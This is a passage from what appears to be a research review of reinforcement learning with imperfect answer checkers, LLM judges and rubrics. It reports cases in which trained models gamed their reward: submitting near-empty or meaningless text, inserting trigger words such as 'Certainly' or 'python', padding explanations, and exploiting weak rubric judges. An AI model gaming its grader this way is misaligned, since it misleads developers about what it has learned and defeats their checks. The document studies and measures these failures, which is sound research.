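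Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured the errors of both kinds of checker. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets, collected 8,000 answers from weaker and stronger models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the key. Two people independently labelled 200 of the answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

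Three common rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on answers from a strong reasoning model. The strictest accepted 86% of the right answers on average and 78% on the hardest set, while Hugging Face's checker averaged 93%. The checkers accepted a smaller share of right answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve complicated questions whose answers the rules handle badly. The sets also favoured the checkers, since they contain only short answers and their creators had mostly chosen questions that rules could check. On a collection that included physics and finance, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

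### Asking a model after the rules reject

To recover some of these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker. It applies the Hugging Face rules first, then uses a language model to examine only the answers they reject. They chose a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its larger models. Offline, the hybrid raised average recall from 93% to 96%, with a precision of 98%.

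The hybrid accepts an answer if either the rules or the language model accepts it. It therefore keeps all the right answers that pass the rules, but nearly every wrong answer also goes to the model, so the hybrid screens out wrong answers no better than the model does. The high offline precision obscures this weakness because most of the accepted answers were right answers that had already passed the rules. About a third of the answers that the rules rejected and the model then accepted were wrong.

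Even so, training with the hybrid produced higher scores than training with rules alone. The model being trained was Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. In each iteration, it wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, and training used no KL-divergence penalty. At the best checkpoint of each run, its average score on six maths tests had risen from 39.8 to 55.1 with rules alone and to 58.3 with the hybrid.

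The size of the gain is uncertain. One of the tests has 40 problems, and with a single attempt at each, one problem moves the six-test average by 0.4 points. A revised version of the paper averages 32 attempts per problem on that test and reports scores of 55.0 and 57.3. The original scores also relied on rule-based marking. When GPT-4o marked the tests instead, the scores were 58.4 and 60.4. The hybrid scored two to three points higher in all three comparisons.

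### The fine-tuned checker

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the small model by making its reasoning shorter and more focused. They took 1,000 new questions, had a stronger model answer each one eight times, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They sampled the small model's own verdicts on these answers, kept about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained the small model on them.

Fine-tuning improved the model's offline results. On answers the rules rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The fine-tuned model raised the hybrid's overall recall by another percentage point without lowering precision.

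At each saved checkpoint, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade them, then compared this reference score with the proxy reward. With the fine-tuned checker, the two scores stayed close until about iteration 450, when the proxy reward jumped without a matching rise in the reference score. Accuracy on the maths tests dropped, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit near-empty or meaningless text, which the checker accepted as matching the answer key. The two scores did not diverge in this way in the runs with rules alone or with the original small model.

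The best checkpoint of the failed run scored 58.1, or 55.6 in the revised figures, so a developer who watched the reference score and stopped training in time would have kept a usable model. But the revised score is only 0.6 higher than the 55.0 achieved with rules alone.

The failure also occurred on other data. On a harder set of maths questions, the scores diverged at about iteration 400, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.5, against 58.7 with rules alone. On the collection that included physics and finance, they diverged after about 200 iterations. The policy's best score on a graduate-level science test was 35.9%, below the 36.4% it had scored before training, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%. With *general-verifier*, a checker that other researchers had trained on many subjects, the hybrid reached 60.6 on the maths tests and 45.0% on the science test, without reward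 hacking.

### Why the offline test gave no warning

The 8,000 test answers and the answers used to make the fine-tuning data were all attempts by capable models to solve the problems. If both sets contain almost no text without an answer, a checker can misjudge such text and still score well. Fine-tuning can even worsen this weakness without lowering either measure.

During training, by contrast, the policy had many opportunities to find the weakness, because it had written about 3.7 million answers by iteration 450. An error that rewards text written without any knowledge of the question is easy to exploit, since such text can earn reward on many questions, whereas a mistake about one unusual pair of expressions helps on only a few. Later experiments with deliberately planted errors showed that not every false positive leads to collapse.

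To test for this weakness directly, Huang and colleagues paired 471 questions with 13 kinds of text that contained no real answer. Most of the LLM judges and trained checkers accepted some of these inputs. The exceptions were two checkers from *xVerify* (2025), trained on answers that GPT-4o and human annotators had labelled over several rounds. The xVerify checkers were built for evaluating models, and in the paper's own comparison even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, outperformed every other method except GPT-4o.

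The table compares the checkers. Precision and recall refer to the answers that the rules rejected, and the last column describes the main maths run.

| Checker | How it decides | Precision | Recall | Trivial inputs accepted | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | Reasons first | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No hacking seen |
| Same model, fine-tuned | Reasons first | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Hacked from about iteration 450 |
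| general-verifier | Reasons first | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No hacking seen |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | Answers directly | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | Answers directly | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No hacking seen |

The fine-tuned model and the smaller xVerify checker had the same recall and similar precision, but the fine-tuned model accepted trivial inputs far more often. Offline accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this kind of error.

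The adversarial test also did not fully predict what happened in training. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance of near-empty text from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered the acceptance of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%. The original model therefore had large weaknesses to both, yet the policy trained with it did not exploit them during the run. A high acceptance rate shows that an exploit exists, but whether a policy finds it also depends on which answers the policy tries.

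### Reasoning before the verdict

A checker that reasons first writes out a comparison and then bases its verdict on it. This lets it handle difficult equivalences, for example by converting degrees to radians, but a strange answer can disrupt the reasoning. In one case Huang and colleagues recorded, the fine-tuned checker misread near-empty text as containing the number in the answer key, so its comparison found a match. In another, it copied out meaningless text, stopped reasoning, and declared a match anyway. A checker that answers directly writes no intermediate text where such mistakes could occur.

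The comparison does not establish that answering directly protected the xVerify checkers, because they were the only direct checkers in the test and had also been trained on about 190,000 examples. Size mattered too. Several general-purpose models with 14 billion parameters or more reasoned first and still accepted fewer than 3% of the trivial inputs, although a maths-specialised model with 72 billion accepted 12%. Models that large take a lot of compute to run on millions of answers, so Huang and colleagues used small ones in training.

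In a later run with the larger xVerify checker in the hybrid, the proxy and reference scores stayed within 0.004 of each other at every reported checkpoint, and accuracy on a competition test was highest at the end. This is encouraging, but the reported results stop at iteration 550, only about 100 iterations after the point where the fine-tuned checker had failed.

### Gains from other trained checkers

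Xu and colleagues also used a model to recover answers that the rules had rejected. Their checker, TinyV, has 1.5 billion parameters and gives a verdict without reasoning first, because a version that reasoned was too slow for training. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, including artificial variations in notation. Running TinyV added 6% overhead to training.

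With TinyV, the average over four maths tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for one 7-billion-parameter policy and from 57.2 to 60.0 for another. Most of the gain came from a set of 250 questions that the researchers selected because rule-based checks grade them poorly. On that set, the first policy improved from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training questions were also ones on which the rules had produced false negatives, so TinyV had more errors to correct than it would on an ordinary collection.

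A trained checker can still be too strict. In *VerifyBench* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues compared checkers on about 4,000 expert-labelled answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The specialised checkers had the highest accuracy but missed more right answers than general-purpose models, which were more likely to accept wrong ones. The best specialised checker was 96.5% accurate in chemistry and 89.1% overall.

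Better rules can sometimes outperform a model. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on answers to the 250 questions from the TinyV work. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The general-verifier model accepted 49.5% of the right answers and 6.3% of the wrong ones. A maths reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

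Tao and colleagues wanted to use the reward model's finer distinctions without letting it overrule the rules. Their method, HERO, converts the reward model's scores into a position *u* between 0 and 1, separately for the accepted and the rejected answers in each group. The reward is then

rejected by the rules: −α + 2αu

accepted by the rules: 1 − β + 2βu

With α and β both at 0.1, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model can change the order within each class, but it cannot rank a rejected answer above an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

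On tests with hard-to-check answers, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. An LLM judge marked the answers. HERO's gain is larger than TinyV's overall average gain, but these tests were chosen because their answers are hard to check.

The rules offer less protection when they reject every answer in a group. Rules alone would then give no training signal, so HERO uses the reward model's ranking instead. If the training procedure divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a small α does not weaken this signal. Suppose one of eight rejected answers has the top score and the other seven share the lowest. The top answer has an advantage of 2.65 whether α is 0.1 or 0.01, the same as if a checker had accepted only that answer.

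## Errors planted in an exact checker (2026)

The developers of the fine-tuned maths checker could not predict which wrong answers it would accept. In 2026, several research groups avoided this problem by taking tasks with an exact check and corrupting its verdicts according to a rule they chose. They trained on the corrupted verdicts and used the exact check only to measure the true reward. This let them study how often a checker errs separately from which answers it gets wrong.

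### From one wrong verdict to a habit

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question. Two are right, but the checker also accepts a wrong one that opens with "Certainly". Each of the three accepted answers then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the other five about −0.77. An exact check would have given the two right answers +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58. The mistake reduces the right answers' advantage by about a quarter and gives the accepted wrong answer the same advantage as the right ones.

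The update also makes the opening "Certainly" more likely. If the checker accepted the wrong answer by chance, this effect averages out over many questions. If it accepts every answer that opens this way, the error is exploitable and the opening becomes more common. When six of the eight answers pass, each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one has −1.73. Once all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so the updates neither remove the opening nor teach the task.

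In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the answer contains.

### How random errors scale the signal

With *f* for the false-positive rate and *n* for the false-negative rate, random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to *J* = 1 − *f* − *n*, as in the first section. Dividing by the standard deviation *σ* of the rewards turns this into a gap of *J*/*σ* between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put this gap into a simple model of training. If *w* is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly and *η* is the learning rate, then

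dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

One factor of *w*(1 − *w*) appears because the policy learns only from contrasts between right and wrong answers, which are rare when nearly all its answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The other appears because a given change in the log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near one half.

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out, and the checker's noise affects only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, nothing changes on average, and if *J* is below zero, wrong answers take over.

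To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after 1,410 steps.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
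| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with *J* at 0.3 differ because of *σ*. When a checker accepts few answers, each acceptance stands out more from its group. On a question that the policy gets right 13% of the time, groups of eight give an average advantage gap of about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. The order should reverse late in training, because the model predicts that wrong answers disappear faster without false negatives.

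The runs were too short to show whether a noisy run eventually catches up with a clean one. The model predicts that it won't if training includes a penalty on KL divergence. The share of wrong answers then settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the starting policy, and a weaker push leaves more wrong answers.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two papers from spring 2026 seem to contradict each other on how much noise training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems with three unit tests each. With probability *p*, they inverted all the test results for a group of answers. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, which is again *J*. Late in training, the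 average score was within one point of the clean run's 89.0 for noise rates up to 20%, two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval for the difference from the clean run goes from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Inverting the results of single answers did more harm than inverting those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4 with single-answer inversions, 89.1 with whole-group inversions and 90.0 without noise, although *J* is 0.8 for both kinds of noise. Whole-group noise either preserves the ranking of the answers in a group or reverses it completely, whereas single inversions scramble it, and dividing by the standard deviation affects these cases differently. The figure for single answers comes from only two runs.

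Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, and they say their results do not cover a checker with persistent blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 70.4 and then declined while the scores the judge gave rose. This looks like reward hacking, though they did only one run with each judge.

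Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the verdicts. Earlier researchers had reported that a maths model learned almost as much from a key full of wrong answers as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these supposedly wrong answers, which the model itself had generated, were correct. Either the original key listed only one of several valid answers, or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

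They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its final accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, was 9.0 points below that of a model trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Across five tests, the average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

The definition of *J* helps explain why wrong keys do more harm than random flips. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer, so *n* is 1 and *J* is −*f*. *J* is most negative when the key contains a mistake that the policy often makes, as it did here. The policy earned about two and a half times as much reward on wrong keys as on correct ones, because it only had to repeat its own errors. Random flips at a moderate rate leave *J* positive on every question, while a partly wrong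 key makes *J* high on some questions and negative on others, a difference that is lost when *J* is averaged over all questions.

*J* does not, however, explain the result when the key contained random numbers. In that case *f* should have been close to zero and the policy should have changed little, but its accuracy fell well below that of the starting model.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human annotators' mistakes. They corrected a set of 600 database-query tasks and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original version.

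Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the two papers study different kinds of noise, random flips in one and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors in the other. Across the 58 studies, they find that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

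Faulty test suites can belong to the last group. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose original tests let some bad programs through. The share of reward going to such programs did not grow during training, though close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

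When researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that level (*J* = 0.4). Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this tolerance for noise may be partly specific to that family.

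### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it is possible to correct for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two methods. The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

(r − f) / (1 − f − n)

With *f* at 10% and *n* at 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as under an exact check. Because the correction divides by *J*, a very noisy checker makes the corrected rewards large and erratic.

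The forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of *n* and rejected ones a weight of *n* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −*J*, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. This method does not need the false-positive rate. The false-negative rate can be estimated during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small language model.

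Both corrections must bypass group normalisation. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo it.

When a small model estimated the false negatives of a rule-based maths checker, the forward correction raised the average score of each of four policies over six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Cai and colleagues also planted errors more often for some answer formats than for others. With these errors, uncorrected training lowered the average from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

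On wrong answer keys, the forward correction did not help even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. It assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but a wrong key accepts one particular wrong answer every time. The correction is also limited against false positives that the policy can trigger, because it gives all accepted answers the same value and so cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one that exploited the checker. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against such errors.

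### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps: a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion. At each step, the model answered each of 64 new questions four times. The table shows how often the models answered new sums correctly on the first attempt.

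| Verdicts used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject right answers containing a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
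| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper sorts the results by how the true reward changes during training. In a delay, it rises more slowly than with an exact check but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors caused delays, though the OLMo model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers.

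Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, but the policy can learn to avoid whatever the checker rejects. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A policy can adapt this way only if the checker accepts some correct answers. If the checker rejected every answer in a subject, the policy could learn nothing there.

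Systematic false positives produced the plateaus and collapses. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 and the learning signal disappeared. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy began otherwise ordinary solutions with it, and most of those solutions were right.

With "python", the policy wrote code it could not run and made up the output, which was nearly always wrong, instead of just adding a word to its usual solutions. The code brought a reward every time, so during training it replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced right answers.

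*J* does not predict this collapse. The checker never rejected a right answer, so *J* was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. That would have ruled out a collapse if the errors had been random.

Real judges can have triggers of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which an LLM judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the policy had started submitting empty answers.

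### Conditional advantage

To predict whether a trigger will cause a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take the answers *S_t* that contain the trigger *t* before training and average their advantages *A\** under the exact check:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The right answers then have an exact advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that occurs in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.96. A phrase that occurs only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

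They then made the checker accept any answer containing a given three-word phrase, and trained the OLMo model on about 60 such phrases, one per run. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase accepted by the checker | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
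| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A phrase with a positive value spreads along with right answers, even if it is rare at first, which leads to a plateau. A common phrase with a negative value causes a collapse. For example, with "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the policy learned to repeat the prompt repeatedly without answering. A rare phrase with a negative value tends to disappear before it can bring much reward, because right answers seldom contain it.

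Calculating this value requires a list of suspected triggers and an exact check on a sample of answers, so it cannot reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its run with that trigger looked like one with an exact check. Accepting approximate answers made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, but caused only a plateau in the other models. The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

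### A lower error rate with a worse result

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the interval of the checker that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it gave worse results, especially for the OLMo model.

This probably happens because a one-sided interval moves the safest target away from the right answer. If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes does best by aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 105 is safer, so the policy learns to overestimate. A developer who compared the two checkers by their initial error rates, or by *J*, would have chosen the worse one.

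The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" led to acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and the training curve was close to that of an exact check.

### Using the exact check occasionally

An exact check may be impractical to run on every answer but feasible occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tried using it for one step in every ten, and runs that had plateaued were then only delayed. With the "python" trigger, the policy still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required an exact check at every second step.

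In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and gave no signal, so all further learning came from the steps with the exact check. Using the exact check on even one step in ten requires 12,800 exactly checked answers over a run of this length, which is easy for sums but a lot of work if each check needs an expert.

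Developers can also try to remove the triggers by fine-tuning a judge on the inputs that fooled it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### An exact reward for explanations

In the arithmetic task, the exact check covers only the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can also score the reasons a model gives. An ordered list of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that explain it.

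A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values settles the decision whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if leaving out any feature makes it insufficient. There are 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to find every minimal sufficient reason. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a score of about 0.55.

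Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against the exact reward and several degraded versions of it. Before training, the model had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases with new access rules. Two runs with the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

One degraded grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary ones. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. A second lenient grader, which measured recall without precision, gave a reward of 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692.

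Another grader checked only the decision. The policy nearly always got the decision right, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true reward drifted down to 0.714.

Random errors did more damage here than in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues. When the grader had a 15% chance of misreading whether each feature was cited, the true reward ended at 0.678, below its starting level. With ten features, though, that error rate affects about 80% of explanations. At 5% per feature, the true reward rose to 0.821.

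A grader that relied on an LLM judge did no measurable harm, with a final true reward of 0.865. The judge only listed the features that the explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from that list. This result comes from a single run and is weak evidence about judges that assess overall quality.

### Auditing a grader before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a measure to predict these results. They wrote test explanations with known citations, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and scored them with both the exact and the degraded grader. Their measure, selection error, is the probability that the degraded grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one gives a selection error of (1 − *J*)/2, so the measure extends *J* to graded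 scores.

The check of the decision alone had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The error was 0.208 for the sufficiency check, 0.132 for the recall check, and 0.090 for the LLM judge on the training rules. In the audit, the sufficiency and recall checks' scores were too high on average, and the judge's were slightly too low.

In the original runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training was roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps that gave a signal. When this product was equal, generous graders caused about 2.3 times as much loss as strict ones. A generous grader can reward a bad habit that the policy can adopt, whereas a strict one mostly withholds reward from good answers. The researchers fitted this relation after the original runs finished, and it underestimated the loss from the decision-only check by about half.

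They then repeated the experiment with different software, two model families and several training settings. The sufficiency check reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. For a given selection error, generous graders again did more damage than strict ones, by an estimated factor of 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check caused a loss of about 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, such as the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. A developer can therefore use the audit to choose between graders, but not to predict how much damage a given grader will cause.

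It also worked under favourable conditions. The researchers had an exact reward to compare against, and their test explanations already included padding, which the policy later learned to add. A test set without padded explanations would have made the sufficiency check look much safer.

Finally, they tested the trained models on real access rules from public software projects. The model trained on the sufficiency check still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average score of all the models, 0.779. On these rules, citing almost everything raised recall more than it lowered precision, so padding raised the score even under the exact reward.

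## Rubric grading in medicine and science

The experiments with planted errors needed tasks that a program could check exactly. Medical advice and scientific explanations have no such check, so developers train models on them with rubrics. An LLM judge marks each answer against the rubric's criteria, and a formula turns those marks into a reward. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), this was becoming the default way to train on open-ended tasks by mid-2026.

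Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the reward as follows. For a prompt with *k* criteria, let *w_j* be the weight of criterion *j*, and let *c_j* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Then

r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

With a single criterion that compares the answer with a key, this is ordinary RLVR.

One question in their medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric, with marks for an imagined answer that recommends the full 780.

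| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met |
| Recommends about 150 over the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the reduced dose | 0.7 | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met |
| Explains that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met |
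| Avoids recommending the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | Not met |

An answer that could harm the patient receives a reward of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. Training would move the policy towards this answer if the others in its group scored lower. The instructions for writing the rubrics describe an answer that misses an essential criterion as invalid, but the formula only deducts that criterion's weight.

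### What rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of computing a weighted sum. Compared with training on marks from the same judge without a rubric, this raised the score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

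GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from answers that suited this particular judge. The multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem, and the gain there was smaller.

A second experiment shows how much the reference answers contributed. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge used in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer. With rubrics written by another model, it scored 32.0% if the rubric writer had not seen a reference answer and 35.9% if it had. With physicians' rubrics, it scored 34.8%. The reference answer alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the plain judge, and turning it into a rubric added about four points.

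### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained with one judge and evaluated with others to find out how much of such a gain is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

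A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference score. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the proxy reward, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the judges read the criteria. On about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other, although models from different companies can still share blind spots.

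Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on the base model's answers with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

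These are shares of all criteria, met and unmet, so the false-positive rates would be higher than the "wrongly credits" column.

The rates describe the judges before the policy has adapted to them. For the training period, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 iterations they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts. For each criterion, let *N* be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let *J* be 1 if all three panel models reject it. With *w* for the criterion's weight,

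exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits leaves out mistakes the judge was already making about the same answers, and requiring unanimous rejection keeps the estimate low.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

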